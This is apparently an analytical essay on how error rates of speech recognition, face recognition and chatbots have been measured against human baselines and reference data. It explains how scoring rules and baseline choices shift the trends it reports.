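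Stolcke and Droppo also tested whether people could tell human transcripts from machine transcripts. At a speech conference in 2017, they showed visitors one of each for the same sentence, along with the reference transcript, and asked which one a person had made. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%. The standard error for guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 353) = 2.7 points, so the result is consistent with chance. But the visitors saw one sentence at a time and couldn't hear the recording, which would have made any pattern harder to notice.

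A later analysis of the same transcripts, *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021), did find patterns. It sorted the words into grammatical words, words that carry content, and conversational words such as "um", "yeah" and "uh-huh". People left out 8% of the conversational words on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome. The machine left out far fewer of these, but on CallHome it was 80% more likely than people to get a content word wrong. At equal WER, people were therefore still better at accurately recording what the speakers meant. Conversational words matter more for a voice assistant, which could use them to tell whether the speaker has finished.

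### The reference comes from people too

A reader commenting on *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post about the Microsoft result on the linguistics blog Language Log, asked who could have made a perfect transcript if professionals get 5.9% of words wrong. Other people made the reference transcript, with more care. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, calls this procedure "somewhat circular" but unavoidable for conversation. The printed text can serve as the reference when people read sentences aloud, but conversation has no such text.

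The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which publishes many of the recordings used in speech research, has measured how closely careful transcribers agree. *What is Quality?* (Cieri, 2006) reports that two careful transcripts of the same telephone calls differed by 4.1% or 4.5%, depending on which one served as the reference. Careful transcription took more than 30 hours of work for each hour of audio. Quicker transcripts by LDC or a commercial firm differed from the careful ones by 6.2–6.6%. A US government research programme was then asking for recognisers with an error rate of 5.6%, a target that its own quick human transcripts would have missed by this measure.

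Simple arithmetic shows what such disagreement does to a measured error rate. Suppose a transcriber gets a share h of the words wrong, the reference gets a share r wrong, and they make the identical mistake on a share s. The scorer then counts an error wherever only one of them is wrong, and none where they agree on the same mistake. If they never make different mistakes on the same word, the measured rate is

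measured error rate = h + r − 2s

With h = 3%, r = 2% and s = 0.5%, the measured rate is 4%. If the two LDC transcripts were equally good and shared no mistakes, each would have been wrong on a little over 2% of the words, and any shared mistakes would make each transcript's error rate higher.

For a perfect recogniser, h and s are zero, so r is the lowest error rate that can be measured. The effect of r grows relative to the true error rate as systems improve. If the reference is wrong on 2% of words, a machine with a true error rate of 40% would have a measured rate of roughly 42%, but one with a true rate of 2% could have a measured rate of 4%, double the true rate.

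Transcribers sometimes disagree where there is no correct answer, because people in conversation leave words unfinished, repeat themselves and mumble. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared original and carefully corrected transcripts of more than a thousand Switchboard calls, totalling 1.3 million words. The two versions differed on about 5% of words, and the differences were concentrated where speakers had stumbled or corrected themselves. The paper also cites LDC's finding that 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcripts were judgement calls, for example about contractions or very fast speech.

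Cieri describes two ways to reduce the problem. One is to score against several transcripts and accept any of their versions. With five independent transcripts, the measured error rate fell by 2.3 points. The other is for transcribers to mark unclear passages, which the scorer ignores. People and machines must be scored against the same number of reference transcripts, because each extra one gives another chance of a match. A person's own transcript must not be among the references.

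### Correcting the Switchboard reference

In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) commissioned a professional linguist, Michael Ellsworth, to check the reference transcripts for the Switchboard half of the NIST test against the recordings. He could consult the original transcripts and those of four commercial human transcription services, but he did not see the output of any recogniser. If having access to human but not machine transcripts influenced his decisions at all, it would have favoured people over machines.

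Faria and colleagues then rescored several recognisers, including a research system from IBM. The IBM system's error rate fell by half, though its output stayed the same.

| Scoring of IBM's research system | WER |
|---|---|
| Original reference and rules | 4.63% |
| Newer official rules for equivalent spellings | 4.39% |
| Corrected reference | 2.72% |
| Either form accepted for contractions and similar words | 2.63% |
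| Hesitations left out | 2.45% |
| Acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" left out | 2.37% |
| Each side of a call scored as one long segment | 2.30% |

The corrected reference accounts for 1.7 of the 2.3 points. Most of the corrections dealt with contractions. The software that prepared the official files had expanded every contraction, so "I'm" became "I am", and Ellsworth restored the form the speaker had used. Faria and colleagues don't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of correcting misheard words. The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting, because both kinds of fault raised the measured error rate.

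They also scored the four human services against the corrected reference. The table adds Microsoft's commercial recogniser and the IBM system for comparison. The last column gives the share of transcribed words that were correct, which ignores omissions.

| Transcriber | Price per minute | WER | Written words that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranscribeMe, "verbatim" | $2.75 | 4.33% | 97.5% |
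| Rev | $1.25 | 4.84% | 97.3% |
| cielo24 | $2.00 | 11.72% | 97.2% |
| TranscribeMe, "first draft" | $0.79 | 12.95% | 97.3% |
| Microsoft's product | $0.033 | 4.50% | 96.4% |
| IBM's research system | | 2.30% | 98.1% |

TranscribeMe's error rate was 4% or 13%, depending on which service the customer paid for. All four human services were about equally accurate in the words they wrote down, so nearly all of the difference comes from omissions. Someone who orders a first draft may well be happy without the repetitions and false starts. The two highest rates are also partly due to the scoring. Those services didn't label the speakers, so the researchers merged both sides of each call into a single reference, and where two people talked at once, the words could end up in the wrong order.

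The IBM system made about half as many errors as the best human service. This is strong evidence that it beat commercial transcribers on these 20 calls, especially as the linguist had seen only human transcripts. It is weaker evidence about telephone calls in general, because most of the speakers were in the training data and IBM's researchers had tuned the system on the test itself. The system also received the calls already cut into sentences, while the human services worked from complete recordings.

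Human and machine error rates are comparable only if they are scored the same way. IBM's 2.30% for its system shouldn't be compared with the 5.1% it measured for people in 2017, because the human rate was scored against the old reference transcripts and the system's against corrected ones. Careful transcribers would presumably also do better against the corrected transcripts.

Changing only the scoring rules can shift the measured human error rate by more than the gap between people and machines. Mansfield and colleagues rescored Microsoft's human and machine transcripts from 2016 but could not reproduce the published figures, because Microsoft had not described in detail how it normalised the text. They got error rates of 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the machine on Switchboard, and 14.0% and 12.9% on CallHome. The published human rate on CallHome was 11.3%, from the same transcripts. The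 team thinks normalisation explains most of the difference. For example, they counted a contraction as one word, which lowers the word count that the errors are divided by.

### Choosing people and conditions

Whether a speech recogniser reaches human level can depend on how skilled the human transcribers are. McGuire cites a 2015 comparison in which crowd workers transcribed two sets of sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. They got 5.0% and 8.1% of words wrong, while the recogniser Deep Speech 2 got 3.6% and 5.0% wrong. But Lippmann describes a 1995 experiment in which college-educated listeners got only about 1% wrong on sentences from the same newspaper, even with car noise in the background. They could replay each sentence, and the experimenters corrected their spelling, which by Lippmann's account can halve a human error rate. The sentences were different, but Deep Speech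 2 would probably have made more errors than these listeners. The transcribers' native language also matters. In another experiment Lippmann describes, native English speakers got 2.6% of words wrong and Dutch listeners 7.4%.

Combining several people's transcripts lowers the rate further. On business news recorded with several microphones, individual listeners had an error rate of 1.9%, and a majority vote of three reduced it to 0.5%. If the listeners' errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been wrong on about 3 × 0.019² = 0.1% of the words. The actual rate was about five times that, presumably because some words are hard for everybody. Each additional listener therefore helps less.

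Training and procedure can also make a large difference. A project at Mississippi State University that corrected the Switchboard transcripts found errors in 8% of the existing words, according to ISIP (1998). Its own checkers at first disagreed on close to 3% of the words in one fairly clear conversation. After the project introduced several rounds of checking with almost immediate feedback, a new checker had an error rate below 1% on the same conversation. This is only one person and one call, but the improvement is larger than the difference between Microsoft's and IBM's human baselines on Switchboard.

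*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which covers testing other kinds of AI systems, recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. It proposes a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school, which suits a claim about what people in general can do. For transcription, a sample of professionals is usually more useful, because they would otherwise do the work.

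*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, uses experts instead. Its developers recruited 24 researchers and paid each to read up on the field for 4–16 hours before starting. At least two attempted each task, with the same time and computing budget as the AI, and the best attempt became the baseline. Like IBM's choice of its best transcriber, this rule makes the baseline depend on how many people attempt each task. If equally able people's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the better of two scores on average 0.56σ above the mean, and the best of three 0.85σ. A developer who hires more experts per task therefore sets a harder target, even if the experts are no better. Publishing the average as well as the best result helps.

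The human error rate now also depends on whether the people may use AI. The experts in *TasteVal* could use an AI model to write their code, but not to design experiments or interpret results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that developers often define a dangerous level of capability by comparison with human experts, without specifying whether those experts have AI help. In transcription, a person who corrects a speech recogniser's draft will probably make fewer errors as the drafts improve. The human baseline would then fall along with the machine's error rate, and the machine might never reach it. A forecast of when machines will match unaided people therefore needs a baseline from people working without AI.

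*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, lists what developers should publish about a human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions, the results and any important differences from the AI's test. Saon and colleagues report most of this for their four transcribers. Xiong and colleagues describe the working conditions well, but not how many people did the work. For speech, the list should also include the reference transcript and the scoring rules, because Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce the 2016 figures without them.

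Microsoft measured a human error rate of 11.3% on CallHome, while IBM measured 6.8%. The difference is log₂(11.3/6.8) = 0.73 halvings, so a machine whose error rate halves every eight years would reach IBM's figure almost six years after Microsoft's.

A forecast for a product also needs a human baseline measured on that product's own recordings. Suppose that 80% of the words resemble Switchboard and 20% resemble CallHome. With Microsoft's figures, the human error rate is 0.8 × 5.9 + 0.2 × 11.3 = 7.0%. If the CallHome-like share rises to 40%, the human rate becomes 8.1%. The human baseline changes with the traffic mix, as the machine's error rate does, so the company has to measure it again when its users change.

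## Speech recognition errors from the 1990s to 2026

The longest record of machine error rates in speech recognition comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that Microsoft and IBM also used to measure human error rates. The best published word error rate (WER) on Switchboard calls fell from 43% in 1995 to 4.3% in 2021. Google released figures for its own recogniser only for 2013 to 2017, and the most useful current scores come from an index that began in September 2025. These three sources use different recordings, so their figures don't form a single series from the 1990s to today.

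### Telephone conversations before 2011

DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for many of the early recordings. Xiong and colleagues recount that researchers began with a small-vocabulary task and moved on to newspaper sentences read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations, each harder for machines than the one before. *Learning string edit distance* reports that the recognisers of summer 1996 got fewer than 5% of words wrong on read speech and more than 45% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. A chart of the error rate on whichever task was current would therefore have made recognisers appear to get worse.

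*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists milestones in recognising telephone conversations. An IBM recogniser had an error rate of 43% in 1995. This is lower than the 1996 figure, probably because the two come from different calls or systems. In 2000, Cambridge University got 19.3% on the Switchboard half of the then-new NIST test. Researchers were still using the 20 calls in that half in 2021, so this is the first result we can compare directly with later ones.

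Progress then slowed. IBM won a government evaluation in 2004 with an error rate of 15.2%, but on a different set of calls. In 2017, Saon and colleagues put the Switchboard error rates of "just a few years ago" at 14%, by which time researchers were already using neural networks. The error rate had more than halved between 1995 and 2000, although some of that drop may be due to the change of calls. It then took roughly a decade to fall by only about a quarter, from 19.3% to 14%.

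### From 14% to 4.3%

In 2011 Frank Seide and other researchers showed that neural networks could greatly reduce errors on Switchboard. By 2015 several groups had reached error rates of 12–15% with fairly simple neural systems. IBM's error rate fell from 10.4% to 8.0% in 2015 and 6.6% in 2016. Microsoft announced 5.9% in October 2016, and a revised report in February 2017 gave 5.8% for its 2016 system. IBM announced 5.5% in March 2017, and Microsoft 5.1% later that year. Errors had fallen by almost two-thirds in about five years.

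Error rates on CallHome, the harder half of the test, were at least two years behind those on Switchboard. IBM's CallHome error rate was 14.1% in 2015 and 12.2% in 2016, Microsoft's was 11.0% in 2016, and IBM reached 10.3% in 2017. IBM's Switchboard error rate was already about that low before its 2015 system.

These are all laboratory results. Xiong and colleagues got their 5.8% error rate by combining many neural networks; the best single network's rate was 6.6%. On an ordinary processor, that network took 11.7 seconds to analyse each second of speech. A graphics processor cut this to 0.15 seconds, but the complete system had to run many such networks.

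Products had much higher error rates on the same calls. With the original reference transcripts and scoring rules, Faria and colleagues measured 8.3% for Amazon's product in early 2022, 8.6% for Microsoft's, 11.1% for Google's and 12.4% for an older IBM model. Amazon's rate roughly matched what IBM's laboratory had achieved in 2015. The products had to find the speech in complete recordings, but that explains only a small part of the gap. When the researchers cut the recordings into sentences first, the error rates of the Google, Amazon and Microsoft products fell by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

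In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported the 4.3% record, which was still the best published result a year later. They also got 5.0% with a system trained on about 300 hours of recordings, compared with 2,000 hours for Microsoft's 2016 system. They described their best result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark".

That limit comes partly from mistakes in the reference transcripts and from the way the transcripts handled contractions. When Faria and colleagues corrected both, the error rates of all six systems they tested fell by 1.7 to 2.4 points. Every figure in the Switchboard series is therefore probably about two points too high.

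The faulty references make progress seem to have slowed more than it did. Subtracting 1.7 points from each result gives error rates of 6.3% in 2015, 3.4% in 2017 and 2.6% in 2021. The fall from 2017 to 2021 is then 24% instead of 16%, which is still much slower than the 46% fall from 2015 to 2017.

### Google's own figures

At Google's 2015 developer conference, Sundar Pichai announced that the company's recogniser had an error rate of 8%, down from 23% in 2013, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Two years later he announced a rate of 4.9% (VentureBeat, 2017). These figures are the best-known series for a recogniser in everyday use, and they fell faster than error rates on Switchboard over the same years.

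The reports don't give the test set, the languages, or how Google chose and transcribed the recordings. We don't know whether the figures cover real traffic. If they do, the mix may have changed between 2013 and 2017. Google had started selling a loudspeaker that people talk to from across the room, and speech from that distance is harder to recognise than speech into a phone held to the mouth. Including such speech only in 2017 would understate the improvement, while dropping difficult languages or unclear recordings after 2013 would overstate it.

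Another figure from Google is hard to reconcile with the series. According to the same VentureBeat report, Google said earlier in 2017 that it had cut its word error rate by more than 30% since 2012. In the series, the rate fell from 23% to 4.9%, a reduction of 79%. That is also more than 30%, but a company would be unlikely to describe such a large improvement that way. The two figures probably refer to different products or tests.

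Google's 2017 figure of 4.9% is also much too low for telephone conversations. The Google product that had an 11.1% error rate on Switchboard in 2022 was a version made for phone calls. Its score suffered because it never writes "uh-huh" and similar words, but even with corrected transcripts and those words left out of the scoring, its error rate was 6.4%. The 2017 figure most likely describes easier speech, such as short requests to a phone.

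Google announced no new error rate at its conferences in 2018 and 2019. A 2019 column in VentureBeat noted that its executives and engineers seemed to avoid the subject, and a spokesperson confirmed that 4.9% was the latest figure the company had shared. The columnist wondered whether progress had stalled or whether Google had shifted its effort to recognisers that run on the phone. Either could explain the silence, but Google may also have seen little publicity value in going from 4.9% to 4.5%. Companies have more reason to publish after a large improvement, so a curve through the published figures probably overstates how quickly error rates fell.

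### Large models and the current index

IBM trained its 2015 system on 1,975 hours of telephone calls. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 340 times as much audio, collected from the web. Many newer systems also use a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to write their transcripts. In November 2025 the *Open ASR Leaderboard* compared more than 60 models from 18 organisations, and those that used a large language model had the lowest error rates in English. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes one such system and warns that language models are prone to hallucination, which means producing text nobody said.

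These models have to handle many kinds of speech, so developers now compare them on mixed collections. The firm Artificial Analysis runs an independent index for products, which it explains in *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. It sends about eight hours of English recordings to each company's public service and combines the error rates on three sets. This is how the score of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, the leader in February 2026, came about:

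| Recordings | Number | Minutes | Weight | Scribe v2's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for voice agents, read aloud | 469 | 250 | 50% | 1.6% |
| Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 | 119 | 25% | 1.8% |
| Company earnings calls | 6 | 115 | 25% | 4.1% |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 2.3%. The six earnings calls contribute 1.0 of the 2.3 points, almost half of the score, so a product could move up several places by improving on these calls alone.

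The prompts are fairly easy material. Volunteers from 17 accent groups read them into their own laptops and phones, about 70% of the time in a quiet room. Artificial Analysis kept only 469 of around 1,300 recordings, after checking that the transcripts matched the audio. This filtering makes the reference transcripts more reliable but may have removed some of the least clear speech.

StepFun, a Chinese company, took first place in September with StepAudio 3. Its error rate was 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its predecessor, according to an Artificial Analysis post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). But by mid-November the index listed StepAudio 3 at 2.5%. Artificial Analysis lists no change to its scoring after May, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had the same 2.6% error rate in November as in August, so a general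 change of method probably doesn't explain the rise. StepFun may have changed its service, or a new test may have replaced the first one.

In late November, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* with an error rate of 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 at 1.9%. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe was fifth when Google released it in August, 24/7 Wall St. reported, but three months later twelve products had lower error rates. Microsoft released three versions of its speech-to-text model within about five months. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the first version fourth in April, behind products at 2.3% and 2.9%. The second version scored 2.4% and the third 2.0%.

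Some of the improvement in 2026 comes from changes in scoring. In April and May, Artificial Analysis began to accept more harmless differences, such as "6-8%" for "six to eight percent". Between February and November, the listed error rate of Scribe v2 fell from 2.3% to 2.2%, that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.1% to 2.9%, and that of Mistral's Voxtral Small from 3.0% to 2.8%. The companies may have updated these products without renaming them, but the new rules are the simpler explanation. The rules would account for 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of the 0.6-point fall in the lowest error rate.

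The choice of company to run a speech recognition model can affect the error rate more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis tested Whisper large-v3 on three companies' servers and got error rates of 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1%, possibly because the companies split long recordings differently or use different settings. A forecaster who knows only the model's name can't tell which of these rates its users get.

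All of these products receive the complete recording before they transcribe it. Voice assistants and live captions need streaming recognition, which transcribes while the person is still talking. Artificial Analysis (2026) began testing this in June on the same eight hours of speech, and the best product, Cartesia's Ink-2, had an error rate of 3.6%. In October a Microsoft product had the lowest error rate, 2.5%, and delivered its text 0.13 seconds after the speaker stopped, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026).

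Streaming transcription is still less accurate. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had an error rate of 4.0% in its streaming version and 2.6% in its non-streaming version, while Microsoft's non-streaming version had 2.0%. Deepgram's Flux, the fastest product in the June test, answered within 0.02 seconds but got 7.4% of words wrong. Streaming scores are therefore the right basis for forecasts about voice assistants.

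### Harder recordings

The first version of the index included meetings recorded with a single distant microphone. Artificial Analysis dropped them in February 2026 because the reference transcripts contained too many mistakes to correct without a lot of judgement calls. The firm now uses meetings only in a separate test, which measures whether products attribute each word to the right speaker, not whether they transcribe the word correctly. The current leaders' scores on the index therefore do not measure how well they transcribe a conversation around a table.

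Tests of other difficult speech in 2025 and 2026 gave much higher error rates than the index. Tay and colleagues found an average error rate of 19.9% on spontaneous English conversation. When Together AI runs them, Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet v3 both have an error rate of 4.5% on the index, while Zhong and Bezzam report about 10% for workplace recordings. The scoring rules differ somewhat, but errors seem to roughly double when people dictate commands and account details.

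Young children's speech is also hard to recognise. Even DrivenData's model gets 31% of words wrong for children aged 3–4. Newer recognisers have not reliably closed the gap in error rates between adults with minority accents and other adults.

Smaller languages also have higher error rates. FLEURS is a widely used test in which people read the same kinds of sentences aloud in many languages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) gives an average of 5.2% over 60 languages, the lowest of the systems it compared. The product page, Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2*, gives 3.4% for the top 25. If those 25 are among the 60, the other 35 languages must average

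(60 × 5.2 − 25 × 3.4) / 35 = 6.5%

or nearly twice as much. This is for read speech, and conversation in those languages is presumably much harder. The average also hides the worst cases, because a few languages with error rates of 20% would barely move it.

### Which figures belong on one line

In the table below, results with the same letter come from the same test, though Google's may not. Each result without a letter is the only one from its test.

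| Date | WER | System | Recordings | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | IBM | Switchboard, earlier test | |
| 1996 | over 45% | Recognisers of the time | Switchboard, earlier test | |
| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM | Telephone calls, 2004 evaluation | |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
| Early 2010s | 14% | First neural systems | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
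| 2016 | 6.6% | IBM | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Microsoft | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
| 2017 | 5.5% | IBM | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
| 2017 | 5.1% | Microsoft | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
| 2021 | 4.3% | IBM | Switchboard, NIST 2000 | A |
| 2013 | 23% | Google | Unknown | B |
| 2015 | 8% | Google | Unknown | B |
| 2017 | 4.9% | Google | Unknown | B |
| February 2026 | 2.3% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Artificial Analysis index | C |
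| September 2026 | 1.7%, later 2.5% | StepAudio 3 | Artificial Analysis index | C |
| November 2026 | 1.7% | Alibaba Fun-Realtime | Artificial Analysis index | C |
| June 2026 | 3.6% | Cartesia Ink-2 | Same index, streaming | D |
| October 2026 | 2.5% | Microsoft | Same index, streaming | D |
| September 2026 | 5.2% | Microsoft | Read sentences, 60 languages | |
| 2026 | 19.9% | Average of seven products | Spontaneous English conversation | |
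| December 2026 | about 10% | Whisper and Parakeet | Workplace English | |
| 2026 | 31% | DrivenData's model | Children aged 3–4 | |

Line A is the only long one, and it shows the best laboratory results on 20 telephone calls. Line B is usable only if Google measured the same kind of speech each time. In 2017 line B is at 4.9% and line A is at 5.1%, but the two lines come from different tests, so their closeness is a coincidence and no reason to merge them. Line C can't start before February 2026, because the index replaced its meeting recordings, corrected its reference transcripts and changed its weights that month.

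The apparent trend depends heavily on which results are compared. Comparing the 45% error rate of 1996 with the 4.3% of 2021 shows errors in conversation falling by nine-tenths in 25 years. Comparing it with the 19.9% of 2026 shows them falling by only a little more than half in 30 years. The second comparison mixes American telephone calls with other conversations, and laboratory systems with products, so it doesn't show that progress was slow. But the first comparison is a poor guide for a company whose customers talk like the people in the newer test.

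Testing old models on new recordings avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis still lists Whisper large-v2, which OpenAI released in 2022, with an error rate of 4.1%. The current leader gets 1.7% on the same recordings with the same scoring, so the error rate has fallen by more than half in about four years. Newer models may have learned from the public recordings that make up half of the score, which would exaggerate the gain, but the other half is private. Researchers could extend the comparison further back by testing any older recogniser that still runs.

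## Errors in face recognition and in chatbots

The record of speech recognition error rates is interrupted whenever researchers change the test recordings. NIST, the US standards institute, avoided this problem for face recognition by running the same test on algorithms from 2013 and 2018. The share of searches that failed to rank the right person first fell from 4.1% to 0.23%. Chatbots have no comparable test, and different organizations have found different trends in their errors. In August 2025 OpenAI reported far fewer factual errors in its new models than in their predecessors. The same month NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news almost twice as often as a year earlier.

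### How NIST counts a miss

A face recognition algorithm compares a new photograph with every photograph in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It can fail to find a person who is in the database (a miss), or it can return a match for somebody who isn't (a false positive). The two rates are

miss rate = failed searches for people in the database / all searches for people in the database

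false positive rate = searches that return anybody / all searches for people not in the database

An algorithm returns only the candidates that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold so that, for example, one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database returns a candidate, and counts the misses at that setting. At that rate, a licensing office that checks 20,000 photographs a day for applicants who already hold a licence under another name would have to review about 20 false alarms a day, if almost all the applicants were honest.

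Detectives with a single photograph of a suspect need no threshold, because they can look through a list of the 20 or 50 most similar faces, however low the scores. For this use, NIST counts a miss when the right person is not on the list or, more strictly, not at the top of it.

### The gain from 2013 to 2018

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) gives the best results on police photographs of 1.6 million people. The halving times in the last column follow from its figures.

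| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 1.1 years |
| Right person not in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% | 1.1 years |
| Right person below the threshold (one false positive in 1,000) | 9.7% | 1.6% | 1.8 years |

NIST announced that face recognition software had become 20 times better at searching a database. The detectives' miss rate fell by about that much, but the licensing office's fell only sixfold.

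Progress was much slower before 2013. Between 2010 and 2013 the Japanese company NEC, which had the most accurate algorithm, cut its misses by about 30%, and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. At NEC's pace, the 4.1% miss rate would have fallen to about 2.4% by June 2018, ten times the rate NIST measured. Grother and colleagues attribute the faster progress to developers replacing older methods with deep neural networks.

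This is better evidence of a trend than anything available for speech. Developers gave NIST sealed programs, which it ran on secret photographs, so nobody could tune an algorithm to the test images. But the algorithms were prototypes from company laboratories, and the photographs were mostly well-lit portraits. Error rates also varied between developers. In a given test, they ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50% for the 2018 algorithms, so an agency that bought one of the less accurate products would have benefited little from the progress.

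The miss rate also depends on the use. On a newer set of photographs of 12 million people, Microsoft's algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold that allowed one false positive in 1,000, the same algorithm missed 15.8%, and the best of its rivals missed 10.7%. In most of its misses, Microsoft's algorithm had ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to distinguish from a chance resemblance. Grother and colleagues blame poor photographs, ageing and lookalikes. When the algorithm could return 50 candidates and had several photographs of many people, it missed only 0.06%. That is close to the rate at which clerks had put the wrong name on a photograph, so this measure had already reached its error floor in 2018.

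NIST still runs the test, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* describes the August 2025 edition, and in August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest edition. Extending the series would require miss rates on the same photographs at the same false positive rate. A high ranking is not enough, because a company can come first whether the lowest miss rate has halved or stayed the same.

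The NIST series has no human baseline because Grother and colleagues left human accuracy out of their study. No person could search 12 million photographs by eye, but after the search, people do compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person.

### People and algorithms on the same pairs of faces

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people and four algorithms on the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be difficult for both people and machines. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that it showed the same person to certain that it showed different people. The face specialists had three months and could use their usual tools.

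The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing one person gets a higher "same person" rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two people, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Who compared the faces | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
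| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| 13 "super-recognisers", people with a natural gift for faces | 0.83 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | 0.85 |
| 30 reviewers, trained to make quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 57 forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |
| One examiner combined with the second 2017 algorithm | 1.00 |

Machines went from the level of a typical student to that of a typical examiner in about two years, so a forecaster who chose the wrong one of these two human baselines would have been off by at most about two years.

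The evidence that the best algorithm outperformed the examiners is weak. Twenty pairs allow at most 100 comparisons between a "same" pair and a "different" pair, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.96 is about three comparisons. Accuracy also varied widely within each group of people. A safer conclusion is that the algorithm was as good as a typical examiner on hard pairs.

The last row shows the results of putting an examiner's ratings and the algorithm's scores on the same scale and averaging them. At least half of these combinations separated the pairs perfectly, and they did better than combinations of two examiners. Averaging helps most when the errors differ, as the examiners' and the algorithm's evidently did here. For a forensic laboratory deciding whether software can replace its staff, the relevant baseline is therefore an examiner who uses the software, and an algorithm that only equals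 an unaided examiner falls short of it.

### Factual errors in ChatGPT

Chatbot errors have no natural unit, so a scorer can count either false statements or answers that contain at least one, and can include or ignore minor errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, uses both units. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. Another language model, also with web access, then identified the factual claims in each answer and checked them. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results.

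| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI presents the fast version of GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning version as the successor to o3. From GPT-4o to the fast version, the share of claims that were wrong fell by 26%, while the share of answers with a major error fell by 44%. Shorter answers probably explain part of the difference, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to go wrong. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per answer, of which 1.0 were wrong, and the fast GPT-5 made 6.5, of which 0.6 were wrong. Longer answers may explain why o3 had more answers with a major error than GPT-4o, despite making slightly fewer errors per claim.

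The 4.8% for the reasoning version also covers only major errors. That model made about 0.34 wrong claims per answer, so up to about a third of its answers could have contained an error of some kind. Comparing chatbots from different companies requires knowing which of these rates each company uses.

The grader makes mistakes too. When people checked the same claims independently, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. Even so, its false alarms can distort a trend. If a share E of claims is wrong, and the grader overlooks a share m of the wrong claims and flags a share f of the right ones, then

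measured error rate = E(1 − m) + (1 − E)f

With E = 3%, m = 10% and f = 2% (invented figures), the measured rate is 4.6%. If the true rate halves to 1.5%, the measured rate falls only 28%, to 3.3%. False alarms keep the measured rate from falling below 2%, just as faulty reference transcripts create an error floor in speech recognition.

### Why OpenAI's later figures don't extend the series

OpenAI has published factual error tests for several later models, but it has changed the prompts.

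| Date | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | Typical of ChatGPT | 4.8% of answers had a major error |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Typical of ChatGPT | Same as its predecessors or slightly better |
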